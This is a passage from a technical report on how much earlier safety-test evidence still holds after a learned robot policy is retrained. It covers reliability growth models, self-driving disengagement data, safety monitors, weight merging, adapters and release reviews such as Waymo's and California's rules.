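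With a uniform prior for the share of updates that do no harm, the probability that the next one is harmless after s harmless updates out of k is

c = (s + 1) ÷ (k + 2).

After eight harmless updates in a row, the estimated probability that the next update is also harmless is 90%. It rises to 95% after 18 and 99% after 98. If one past update made the robot less safe, the developer needs 38 updates in total to reach 95%.

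Developers can easily count their past updates, but they need a great many trials to find out which ones were harmless. Reliably detecting an increase from 1 to 2 harmful contacts per 1,000 trials takes about 18,500 trials of each version. A history of 18 updates involves 19 versions, so testing them all to that standard would take about 350,000 trials, or 29,000 robot-hours. A full re-test of version B would take 250 robot-hours, so no developer would build such a history just to avoid re-testing.

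A developer with a large fleet might get a sample of 18,500 tasks from normal work. At twelve tasks an hour and eight hours a day, 100 robots would complete that many in about two days. The robots would need to detect harmful contact reliably, and the mix of work would have to stay the same between versions, or the effect of a change in customers could be mistaken for an effect of the new policy. It is also a grim way to gather evidence, because a version that only just met the limit would cause about 18 harmful contacts during the measurement.

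The history should contain only updates like the one under assessment. If version B comes from supervised fine-tuning without replay, earlier updates that mixed in old demonstrations are weak evidence about it. If every earlier release passed a regression suite first, the resulting c applies to version B only if it has passed an equally demanding suite. The developer also has to count updates that it withdrew after release, or the history will look better than it was.

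A history of past updates, even a perfect one, supports only the weaker of two beliefs that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish. The weaker belief is that systems of the new type usually match systems of the old type. The stronger, which the robot table above requires, is that this particular system is no worse than its predecessor, whatever the predecessor's true rate. The developer can partly check the stronger belief by grouping past updates according to how safe the starting version was. If updates to the safest versions reduced safety more often than other updates did, an assessor should take c for version B from that group alone, because version A, with 3,000 clean trials, probably belongs in it.

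## Forecasting from failures across successive versions

A developer's past versions also show how quickly failures have become rarer. Engineers fit a curve, called a software reliability growth model, to the failures of successive versions and extend it into the future. The model uses trials of every earlier version, including those that failed often.

### How a growth model works

The model's input is a list of failures, each recorded with the total amount of testing up to that point. For a robot, this total could be the number of trials run across all versions. Engineers correct the software as failures appear, so the gaps between failures should get longer. The model uses those gaps to estimate the current failure rate, the likely wait until the next failure and the amount of testing needed to reach a target.

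Many of these models treat failures as random events whose rate changes as testing continues. They differ in their assumptions about removing faults. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence systems, lists many models, including the three below.

| Model | Expected failures by trial t | Assumption about removing faults |
|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | a × (1 − e^(−bt)) | The software starts with about a faults, all equally likely to cause a failure, and engineers remove each one when it appears |
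| Musa–Okumoto | ln(1 + λ₀θt) ÷ θ | Each failure leads to a fix that lowers the failure rate by the same percentage, so early fixes help most |
| Power law (Duane) | α × t^β | No particular mechanism; if β is below 1, failures become rarer at a steady proportional pace |

Suppose a developer's robots caused 10 harmful contacts in their first 1,000 trials and 20 by trial 4,000. Four times as much testing doubled the number of failures, so in the power law 4^β = 2 and β is 0.5. The current failure rate is then

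β × failures so far ÷ trials so far = 0.5 × 20 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0025.

If the trend continues, there will be 40 failures by trial 16,000, and the rate will have fallen to 0.00125. The other two curves can pass through the same two points, but they give very different forecasts.

| Model | Rate at trial 4,000 | Forecast rate at trial 16,000 | Trial at which the rate reaches 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
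| Goel–Okumoto | 0.0012 | 0.0000008 | 4,250 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 0.0020 | 0.00055 | 8,600 |
| Power law | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 25,000 |

Goel–Okumoto is so optimistic because its curve implies that only two faults are left. The exact times of all 20 failures would give some reason to prefer one curve, but 20 is a small sample. Even if the power law is correct, so few failures leave the current rate uncertain by a factor of almost two in either direction.

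Suppose the latest version ran the last 500 of those trials without a failure. By themselves, these trials put an upper limit of 0.006 on its failure rate at 95% confidence. The power law's 0.0025 is a best estimate, not an upper limit, and it relies on 3,500 trials of older versions and the assumption that the latest version follows the trend. If the last update had instead doubled the rate to 0.005, there would still be an 8% chance of 500 trials without a failure.

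A smooth curve can also mislead because a robot's failure rate changes in steps when the developer installs a new version. If a single version had run all of the last 3,000 trials and failed 10 times, its observed rate would be 0.0033. The power law would still give 0.0025, because it assumes the robot kept improving during those trials.

### Forecasts for self-driving cars

Researchers have tested growth models on self-driving cars because California used to require companies to report disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the self-driving system. In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, Merkel (2018) used reports from Waymo, which had driven over 1.4 million miles in the state, and Cruise, which had driven about 141,000, to compare the Musa–Okumoto and Gompertz models. The Gompertz curve is S-shaped because testers find few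 failures at first, more as they gain experience, and fewer as faults run out.

Musa–Okumoto fitted the data much better than Gompertz. Its standard error, a measure of the typical gap between the curve and the data, was 2.5 for both companies, compared with 5.7 and 7.6 for Gompertz. Merkel then fitted the models to the first two-thirds of the months and compared the curves with the remaining months. The software found no plausible Gompertz curve. Musa–Okumoto's forecasts were broadly right, though it predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise. Merkel cautions that miles driven in California are an incomplete measure of testing. Waymo also tested in simulation and on private land, and was moving much of its road testing to Arizona.

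Zhao and colleagues checked forecasts against 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. After each disengagement, they used eight growth models to predict the median distance to the next. The reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points within the month and repeated this to see how much the placement mattered.

They then checked whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. If a model gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will come within 2,000 miles, predictions like that should come true about 30% of the time. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated.

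Recalibration uses a model's past errors to correct its next forecast. Suppose half of the past gaps between disengagements were shorter than the model's predicted 40th percentile, when only 40% should have been. The model has been too optimistic, so the engineer uses its 40th percentile as the new median. In Zhao and colleagues' data, this removed most of the bias from most models and brought their forecasts closer together. The best estimate at the end of the 51 months was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Zhao and colleagues note that the model with the best record so far can be overtaken as more data arrive, so engineers have to keep checking.

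*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) studied four companies over the 24 months to November 2019. It compared three standard curves, including a Weibull curve that levels off over time.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles | Best-fitting standard curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.08 | Gompertz |
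| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.12 | Gompertz |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.23 | Weibull |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.59 | Musa–Okumoto, with no improvement |

The Gompertz model, which had performed poorly in Merkel's study, fitted best for the same two companies in the study by Hong and colleagues, although its lead for Waymo was negligible. The two studies covered different periods, and Hong and colleagues modelled the rate per mile as a function of calendar time, while Merkel used accumulated miles. A developer therefore can't choose a model just because it worked on an earlier project, or even on an earlier stage of the same one.

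For Pony AI, the estimated rate fell from about 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles to 0.1, but all the events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, and none of the three curves matched the company's record well. Hong and colleagues tested only how well the curves described past data, so their results do not show how accurate the forecasts would have been.

A total can also hide opposite trends. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, separated Waymo's disengagements by cause. The frequency of those caused by software rose and then fell, markedly so after about six months. The power law fitted this pattern so poorly that they ruled it out for forecasting. Disengagements caused by perception errors showed no improvement, and their rate per mile rose at high mileages. The data didn't record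 software versions, so Jäger and colleagues had to assume that all the cars in their software analysis received the same updates.

### Why disengagements are a poor stand-in for accidents

California has since dropped the reporting requirement. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles explained that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had to count every time the self-driving mode ended, even when a driver took over as a routine precaution. They must now report when a driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.

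Accidents and disengagements can follow different trends. Merkel discusses an earlier analysis of Waymo's cars, which found that accidents had risen in proportion to the distance driven, so the accident rate had not fallen even though disengagements had become much rarer. Merkel attributes this to other drivers, who caused many of the accidents, and to Waymo's safety drivers, who prevented other accidents by taking over. That is plausible, but it also means nobody could have predicted the accident rate from the disengagement rate alone.

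The number of disengagements depends on both the car's software and the people supervising it. Zhao and colleagues point out that as a car improves, its safety driver may trust it more and pay less attention, and so fail to take over when necessary. A company that regulators judge by its disengagements also has a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before intervening.

Intervention counts for a robot arm have the same weakness. Suppose operators stop the old version 20 times in 1,000 trials, and one of those stops prevents a harmful contact. They stop the new version 10 times in another 1,000 trials, and two of those stops each prevent a harmful contact. The new version needs half as many interventions, but its risk of harmful contact without operators is twice as high.

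### How retraining breaks the assumptions

The Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto models describe engineers finding and removing faults while leaving the rest of the program mostly unchanged. Retraining a policy to correct one failure, however, can change the robot's behaviour everywhere and erase earlier skills. Chance variation in training can also look like a trend. For example, a curve through the scores of Spigler's three fixed-camera policies would show a sudden decline, even though the policies differed only in their seeds.

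Even ordinary software often does not improve steadily. The National Research Council concludes that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development, mainly because corrections sometimes introduce new defects. It adds that the same software can fail at different rates in different uses, so a curve fitted in one setting may not apply in another. For AI, *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) questions the traditional assumption that reliability approaches 100% with enough testing.

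But a model with false assumptions can still forecast accurately. Zhao and colleagues note that the plausibility of a model's assumptions has been a poor guide to how well it predicts. Musa–Okumoto was reasonably accurate for Waymo's cars, which also rely on machine learning. A robot developer could try several models and judge them by their past forecasts, but this requires a long series of failures. A developer that has released only four versions has only three updates from which to learn a trend, however many failures the robots have had.

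### A worst-case limit on the failure rate

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, derived a limit that does not depend on choosing a curve. Suppose a program starts with N faults, and one of them causes a failure in each trial with probability λ until engineers remove it. The chance that this fault survives T trials and then causes a failure in the next one is

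λ × (1 − λ)^T.

A fault that causes frequent failures has almost certainly gone by then, and a very rare one makes little difference. The worst case lies between them, at λ = 1 ÷ (T + 1), where the chance is just below 1 ÷ (e × T), with e about 2.718. Adding the limits for all N faults gives

expected failure probability after T trials < N ÷ (e × T).

With ten faults and 4,000 trials, the limit is 0.92 in 1,000, assuming engineers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) multiplies the limit by the number of failures needed before a fix works. If each fault takes three failures to fix, the limit rises to 2.8 in 1,000.

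The formula gives an upper limit on the average failure rate across many possible programs, so a particular program's rate can be higher. If each of the ten faults caused a failure in 1 in 4,000 trials, there would be a 29% chance that five or more were still present after 4,000 trials, which would make the failure rate at least 1.25 in 1,000.

The limit also assumes that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged and that the conditions of use stay the same. Bishop gives the example of a commercial teleswitch, a remotely controlled electrical switch, whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, possibly because it had moved from field trials to full operation. Corrections can also introduce faults that make the failure rate jump and then fall again, although Bishop expects the limit to hold over longer periods.

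Nobody knows how to count the faults in a retrained policy with millions of weights. Any fault that retraining introduces has been through no trials, so its T starts at zero. If version B had just two new faults, the limit for those two would be 7.4 in 1,000 after 100 trials. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take 736 trials in total, even if every old fault were gone.

### Trends in learned policies

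No published study seems to have fitted a reliability growth model to successive versions of a learned robot policy. Zhao and colleagues knew of only one growth model designed for machine-learning software, a modified form of Musa–Okumoto. Most work that combines growth models and machine learning uses machine learning to forecast failures in ordinary software, as in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling* (2025).

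Robotics papers report some of the necessary data. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system in which robots detect their own failures and call for human help. Over two rounds of fine-tuning, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an earlier method, but three evaluations are too few to test a forecast. *Habilis-β* (2026) evaluates a VLA in continuous runs, typically an hour long, and records an intervention when the robot takes too long over a task or an operator stops it. A developer who kept such logs for every version could fit a growth model to them, but would need to separate dangerous failures from delays.

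The closest public example of a trend in a retrained policy is Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, which the company trains end to end on driving data. Tesla doesn't publish disengagement figures, so volunteers record them on a website. In a 2026 blog post, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth examined why the distance between critical disengagements seemed to fall sharply after version 14.1. That version's peak of 9,300 city miles came from a small group of early users. As more people drove version 14, the estimate settled at roughly 1,500 to 2,000 miles, still several times the figure for version 13.

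Roth found a real setback in version 14.3.2. The share of drives without any disengagement fell, and Roth blames a rewrite of the compiler, the software that converts the model into instructions for the car's computer. The rate of critical disengagements didn't change, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have missed the setback. Performance was already recovering in the next version.

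Roth also extended the long-term trend, in which the distance between critical disengagements doubled about once a year. The fit used six points, and by 2032 the top of its 90% prediction interval was roughly a hundred times the bottom, a gap equal to more than six years of progress at that pace. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the volunteers are not a random sample of drivers.

### Planning tests and spotting a break in the trend

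Growth models are most useful for planning. In the power-law example, the developer can expect to run another 21,000 trials, or 1,750 robot-hours, and see another 30 harmful contacts before the rate reaches 1 in 1,000. That may be a good reason to redesign the robot instead of continuing to correct it. The other two curves predict 250 and 4,600 more trials, so the developer should plan for the whole range unless one model has clearly forecast better in the past.

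The developer can also compare the next version with the forecast. The power law predicts 2.4 failures in the 1,000 trials after trial 4,000. If the new version fails six times or more, the developer should investigate, because that would happen only about 3% of the time if the trend had continued. The same comparison can help with live failures after release. It works sooner for common failures, such as dropped cups.

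None of this can show that a particular version is safe. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the forecast that matters is the one made just after the latest change, which may have sharply raised the failure rate. A growth model can't reflect that increase until new failures occur. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the forecast to form prior beliefs about the current version, which the developer would then test with new trials.

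Version A's record shows how unreliable the trend could be for version B. Suppose earlier versions had followed the power-law example up to trial 4,000, and version A then ran its 3,000 clean trials. The curve would have predicted 6.5 failures in those trials, with about a 0.2% chance of none. Version A would therefore be much safer than the trend predicted, perhaps because of a better design or a lucky training run. If the cause was a lucky training run, version B could return to the old curve, which at trial 7,000 gives a failure rate of 1.9 in 1,000, almost twice the limit.

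## Updating the robot so that more evidence survives

Old trials provide little evidence about version B if the update could have changed any part of the robot's behavior. The developer can limit what changes, for example by leaving the parts that prevent injury unchanged or by restricting how far training can move the policy.

### Safety functions outside the policy

Many robots have safety functions that involve no learning. A speed limiter cuts any command above a set speed, a force limit halts the arm when it meets too much resistance, and a stop function halts it when a sensor detects a person too close. If the developer retrains only the policy, some of the evidence about these functions still holds.

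| Evidence from before the update | Does it hold for version B? |
|---|---|
| The limiter cuts every command above the set speed | Yes, if its software, settings and connection to the policy are the same |
| The arm stops from full speed within a measured distance | Yes, for the same arm and loads no heavier than those tested |
| The force limit trips at the set force | Yes, if the sensors and settings are the same |
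| The stop function catches 99% of dangerous actions | No, because version B may take different dangerous actions |
| The stop function rarely halts the arm needlessly | No, because version B may work closer to people |

Tests of how a function responds to a given input don't depend on the policy, but rates measured over trials do, because the policy affects which inputs occur.

The best case is a limit that makes contact harmless whatever the policy does. If a light arm moves too slowly to injure anyone in a collision, harmful collisions can occur only when the limiter fails. But low speed may not prevent injury when the arm traps a hand against the table or holds a knife, and version B may pick up knives that version A used to drop.

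Zhao and colleagues suggest that verified safety functions of this kind could justify strong confidence in a self-driving car before road testing. A good record with another policy is weaker evidence. Popov (2012) notes in *Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems* that a component's past record can support expectations about its reliability in a new operating environment but does not guarantee it. Retraining the policy gives the stop function a new operating environment. Popov also treats the interface between old and new parts as a component that can fail. For example, the limiter might misinterpret commands if version B sends them on a different scale.

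### When a monitor's 99% no longer applies

Suppose a monitor stops the arm during dangerous actions. It catches 99.8% of them when it can see the person's hand, but only 60% when the arm hides the hand. Retraining makes version B much better at avoiding visible hands and worse at avoiding hidden ones.

| Per 1,000 trials | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions, hand in view | 49 | 5 |
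| Dangerous actions, hand hidden | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful contacts that the monitor misses | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of dangerous actions caught | 99% | 80% |

Version B takes a fifth as many dangerous actions but causes four times as many harmful contacts, which is twice the permitted rate. An assessor who applied the old 99% figure to version B would expect only 0.1 harmful contacts in 1,000 trials.

Harmful contacts can fall even when the monitor catches a smaller share of dangerous actions. If version B had kept hidden-hand actions at 1 in 1,000, the monitor would have caught only 93% of its dangerous actions, but harmful contacts would have fallen to 0.4 in 1,000.

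Terrosi and colleagues call it "illusory" to think an assessor can measure a monitor's coverage once, then multiply the share it misses by each new controller's rate of dangerous situations. They recorded simulated drives in which a car crashed without its monitor, then replayed them with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds. A robot developer could measure coverage for version B similarly, using a dummy hand.

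Testing the monitor with random trials would take almost as many trials as a full re-test. If version B takes a dangerous action in 1% of trials, the monitor must catch at least 90% of those actions to meet the limit. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 dangerous actions without a miss, and random testing would need about 2,900 trials to produce them. Staging the dangerous actions would take far fewer trials, but the mix of staged actions must match the mix that version B produces.

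Learned monitors may depend even more on the policy. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that predict task failure from a policy's internal signals, using 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms. They fitted each monitor on ten runs of one task, then applied it to another task with separately fine-tuned weights. The average chance that a monitor ranked a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one fell from 62% to 54% (guessing would give 50%). The task and the weights changed together, so the drop can't be attributed to the weights alone, and there was almost no drop for π0.

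When Jadhav and colleagues refitted the monitor's last layer after every run, the average after the switch was 66%, though there was no gain in the first ten runs. The formal guarantee of timely warnings in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) also weakens if the runs used to calibrate the monitor differ from those in use, for example because another policy produced them.

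### Adding a monitor to an unchanged policy

The developer could instead leave version A's weights unchanged and only add a monitor. If the monitor can only stop the arm, and stopping never hurts anyone, it can only remove failures. Version A's 3,000 clean trials would then support the same limit for the robot with the monitor.

The weak point is the assumption that stopping is harmless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures a monitor's safety gain by comparing the same system with and without it. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with negative values for monitors that make the system less safe. Terrosi and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes hard after a false alarm and is hit from behind. They also warn that a controller may learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely, but that prompt the monitor to take risky emergency action. Their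 simulations left out both effects.

Suppose version A of a robot policy causes 0.5 harmful contacts per 1,000 trials, and a monitor prevents 90% of them, leaving 0.05. If the monitor also stops the arm needlessly in 2% of trials, and 1 in 20 of those stops causes the arm to drop something on a person, the needless stops add 1 injury per 1,000 trials. The total is then 1.05 per 1,000 trials, more than twice the original rate.

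The developer can check for needless stops by running the monitor on version A's logs, provided the logs include the sensor readings that the monitor uses. If the monitor never triggers in a logged trial, the robot would have behaved the same way with the monitor running, so the clean result is still valid. If it triggers in 60 of the 3,000 trials, recreating those situations on the robot takes about five hours.

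### Averaging the old and new weights

Most updates do have to change the policy. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, present a simple way to limit the change, called RETAIN. After ordinary fine-tuning, they average each weight with its old value:

merged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × fine-tuned weight.

An α of 0 gives back the old policy and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The group tested RETAIN on a real arm with two new tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting plates in a rack. They used about 50 and 100 demonstrations, respectively, recorded in a single setting. They chose α from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 using one unfamiliar scene, then tested the merged policies in other scenes.

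Ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials in the demonstrated setting but only 30% to 50% in unfamiliar scenes. In unfamiliar scenes, RETAIN succeeded in more than 60% of trials with the plates and nearly 80% with the whiteboard. It also did about as well as the original policy on 44 other real-world tasks. Yadav and colleagues say they don't fully understand why merging works so well.

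The merged policy is new, so neither the old trials nor any trials of the fine-tuned policy tested it. Moving the weights halfway to the fine-tuned policy's doesn't move the behaviour halfway. In simulation, merged policies whose weights were too close to the old policy's had almost no success on the new tasks.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) measured how the same idea affects negative flips in text classifiers. On requests to a virtual assistant, retraining with extra data gave a negative flip rate of 3.3%. Starting from the old model reduced this to 2.8%, and also averaging the weights reduced it to 1.4%, with no loss of accuracy. But when the update added a new category of news article, averaging gave 3.6%, compared with 3.5% for ordinary retraining.

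When Schumann and colleagues averaged the weights of the old model with those of a model retrained from the original pretrained weights, the result was much less accurate than either model. A developer who wants to merge the old and new versions should therefore start retraining from version A's weights.

A regression suite with fewer negative flips takes less robot time to investigate. In a suite of 1,000 cases, lowering the rate from 3.3% to 1.4% reduces the number of flips from 33 to 14. Rerunning each flipped case ten times on each version then takes 23 robot-hours instead of 55. The developer can also try other values of α without retraining, but has to choose one before the final safety trials.

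Merging doesn't help much with exact replay, because even a small α is likely to change almost every continuous action slightly.

### Low-rank adapters and local repairs

A low-rank adapter limits the kind of change that training can make. For each layer of the network, it adds a correction to the frozen weights:

output = W₀x + BAx,

where x is the layer's input, W₀ holds the old weights, and A and B are small matrices. Training starts with B at zero, so the policy initially behaves exactly as before. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, used the smallest possible adapter, of rank 1, to fine-tune trotting and jumping policies for the four-legged Go2 robot by reinforcement learning. If the robot's state became unsafe, a separate recovery policy took over and returned it to a stable stance.

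For trotting, full fine-tuning without the recovery policy caused an average of 14.25 falls, collisions and similar failures during training across four seeds. Adding the recovery policy reduced this to 7.5, and using the adapter as well reduced it to zero. For jumping, the average fell from 69 failures with full fine-tuning and no recovery policy to 2 with both the recovery policy and the adapter. SLowRL also cut fine-tuning time by 46.5%.

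Using a recovery policy makes training on the robot cheaper and safer, but the failure counts don't show how safe the finished policy is without it. A low-rank adapter limits the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they move, so in supervised learning it can offer little protection against forgetting. *Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a forgetting score of 78.8 points for adapters trained on one simulated task after another, compared with 74.6 for ordinary sequential fine-tuning of π0.

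A local repair changes the training targets only around a known mistake. REDIRECT, which Zhang and colleagues tested on towel folding, compares flawed demonstrations with good ones to find where their actions diverge. Where they diverge, it trains the policy to copy the next movements from a similar good demonstration. At the same time, it replays good demonstrations and removes the part of each correction that conflicts with them.

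On three simulated tasks, REDIRECT raised average success from 68.2% to 90.3% using 1% of the computation of full training. The repaired policies failed from 5.0% of the starting states where the original policies had succeeded. When the same local corrections were made without replay, the figure was 58.6%. When the flawed demonstrations contained several kinds of mistake, REDIRECT lost 12.7% of earlier successes.

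The repair also affected movements outside the part it targeted. For one policy on a real arm, actions changed by 7.4% of their usual range around the mistake and by 3.1% after the gripper had released the object. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same amount of training changed the later actions by 1.4%. Zhang and colleagues say they have empirical evidence that the repair preserves other behavior, but no guarantee.

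A developer can start by testing situations close to the repaired mistake, where a bad correction should show up quickly. Trials of the rest of the task don't carry over automatically, because the robot's policy has changed there too.

### Training the new policy to match the old one

The developer can also use version A's outputs to train the new policy. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues give the old policy a camera image from a new task with an instruction from an old task, and record the actions it outputs. They then train the new policy to output the same actions for the same inputs, and also train it on the new demonstrations and a small sample of old ones.

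On one set of simulated tasks, this reduced the forgetting score from 15.3 points with replay alone to 7.4. On a real arm that learned five tasks in sequence, final success was 86%, compared with 78% for replay alone and 16% for ordinary sequential fine-tuning.

Using old instructions when the new policy copies the old one avoids a conflict with the new demonstrations. If the new policy had to copy both under the same instruction, it would have two different targets for the same image. An earlier method that used the same instruction for both scored only 9.1% for learning new tasks in the simulation, compared with 85.4% for replay alone.

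Version B has the same tasks and instructions as version A, so training it to copy version A would conflict with the new demonstrations wherever they show a different movement. The developer could limit the copying to scenes where version A's response should stay the same, such as a hand crossing the gripper's path. Version B might then fail fewer staged hazards, but the developer could no longer use the recordings of those scenes as independent replay logs.

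Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) took another approach in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, which studied updates that add new categories to an image classifier. A classifier's margin is the gap between its score for the correct category and its highest score for any other. During training, the researchers added a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories, which forced the network to learn larger margins for the old ones. The network also learned from the correct answers of both the old model and a separately trained new one.

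Negative flips fell from 14.0% to 9.3% on a collection of small images and from 9.2% to 6.1% on ImageNet, and overall error also fell slightly. As with averaged weights, a developer would have fewer flips to investigate in a regression suite. A robot policy has no direct equivalent of these categories, but the developer could try to preserve a margin such as the clearance between the gripper and a hand.

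### Average preservation and rare failures

None of these methods by itself bounds the rate of a rare failure. Schumann and colleagues got the lowest negative flip rate in the text-classifier experiments, 0.5%, by averaging several new models with the old one. If a robot had that rate and one flip in five were a harmful contact, those contacts alone would reach the limit of 1 in 1,000.

A limit on how far the weights move does not solve this. To derive a limit on harmful contact from it, the developer would need to know how much a change in weights can alter an action and how much an altered action can alter the rest of the trial, and the experiments did not measure either.

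The methods can still strengthen an argument that version B is no worse than version A. If a developer makes every update in the same constrained way and records safety results as well as task success, its history of updates becomes more relevant to that argument.

### Adapters that are switched off for other tasks

The argument for reusing trial evidence is stronger if the new weights are inactive for most of the robot's work. The developer can freeze version A's weights and train an adapter for one task. The adapter is off for every other task, so the BAx term disappears and the policy computes the same actions as version A.

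Suppose the new demonstrations concern one task that makes up 10% of the robot's work. If version A's trials followed the same mix, about 2,700 of the 3,000 were on other tasks and still count. With about 300 clean trials of the adapted task, the developer has 3,000 clean trials in the right proportions and can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 for the work as a whole. The new trials take 25 robot-hours, compared with 250 for repeating all 3,000.

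The claim for the adapted task alone would be about 1 in 100, which is too weak for a customer who uses the robot mainly for that task. The overall claim also no longer holds if the task's share of the work grows well beyond 10%.

Before counting the 2,700 old trials, the developer has to show that the adapter has no effect on them. Replaying their logs with the adapter off should reproduce every action exactly. This check is worthwhile, even though the mathematics seems to guarantee the result, because some software adds an adapter to the main weights for speed and subtracts it afterwards, which can leave small rounding errors.

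The switch needs its own evidence. If an operator selects the task from a menu and a fixed rule loads the adapter, conventional software tests may be enough. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues describe a system called CLARE that instead adds adapters as a robot learns and selects among them automatically. The developer of such a system would have to run the selector on all 2,700 logs and treat any trial in which it turns on the new adapter as a deviation that needs a rerun.

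One task can also affect the next even when the robot switches between them correctly. The robot may carry over its memory or an unfinished chunk of actions, so the developer should clear both when the task changes. The adapted task may also leave the workspace in a different state than it did under version A. If version B stacks pans at the edge of the table, the next task starts from a scene that version A's trials may never have included.

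## Releasing the new version and collecting fresh evidence

Even for a narrow update, someone has to decide how much testing version B needs before release, how many robots should run it first, and when to withdraw it. Some companies and regulators have set rules for these decisions in advance, and the rules differ on whether retraining alone requires new evidence.

### Sorting updates by the evidence they need

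A robot developer can sort updates by which parts of the safety claim they could affect.

| Update | What it could change | Evidence needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| New logging or menu software | The timing of actions | Exact replay and a check for delays |
| An adapter for one task, switched off for the rest | That task and the scenes it leaves behind | New trials of the task, replay of the others |
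| Fine-tuning of the whole policy for the same work | Any movement | A regression suite, then new trials, with fewer if an argument for carryover holds |
| A new gripper, site or speed limit | The operating conditions | New trials in the new conditions, even with the same weights |

An engineer's label for an update is only a first guess. If an update labeled as a logging change produces a different action in replay, the developer should find the cause before release. If the policy itself has changed, the update should be classified as fine-tuning.

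Small updates also add up. Suppose ten successive releases each change the robot's actions in 1% of trials. A developer who compares each release only with the one before will measure a 1% deviation rate every time, but the tenth release may act differently from the originally tested policy in almost 10% of trials. Comparing each release with the last fully tested version shows the accumulated change.

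### Waymo's release review

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company repeats the analysis behind its first driverless launch before any major change, which includes safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle platforms. Waymo doesn't explain how it decides whether a software update is relevant to safety, which is the difficult judgement for a retrained policy.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo's reviewers apply.

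| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement, and the risk from any it fails |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
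| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in test scenarios and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
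| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed and resolved known risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending them |

Most of these criteria would suit a robot arm with small changes, such as counting harmful contacts per 1,000 trials instead of collisions per million miles. But Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, so an outsider can't tell how strict the review is. No criterion outranks the others. The reviewers use judgement to combine the results, because the group thinks nobody can yet reduce such different risks to one number. A single event can still block a release, and this has happened.

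At Waymo, the expert responsible for each method writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax one after a bad result.

Reviewers combine tests of the new release with service data from earlier approved versions that "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". They use the older data to look for trends and regressions. The predicted collision rate also draws on past collisions and near-collisions, including simulations of how such events could have gone differently. Reviewers have less confidence in some sources than in others, and their reliance on each can depend on how much the update changed.

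This is partial carryover, which the strict same-version rule would forbid. Favarò and colleagues give no formula for judging when an old version is still relevant, so Waymo's experts face the same problem as an assessor deciding how much weight to give version A's trials. Waymo does, however, have far more service data than a typical robot developer.

### When the law requires new evidence

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company with light vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can apply to test without one. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 50,000 driverless test miles as well before the company can offer driverless rides commercially. The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed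 by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

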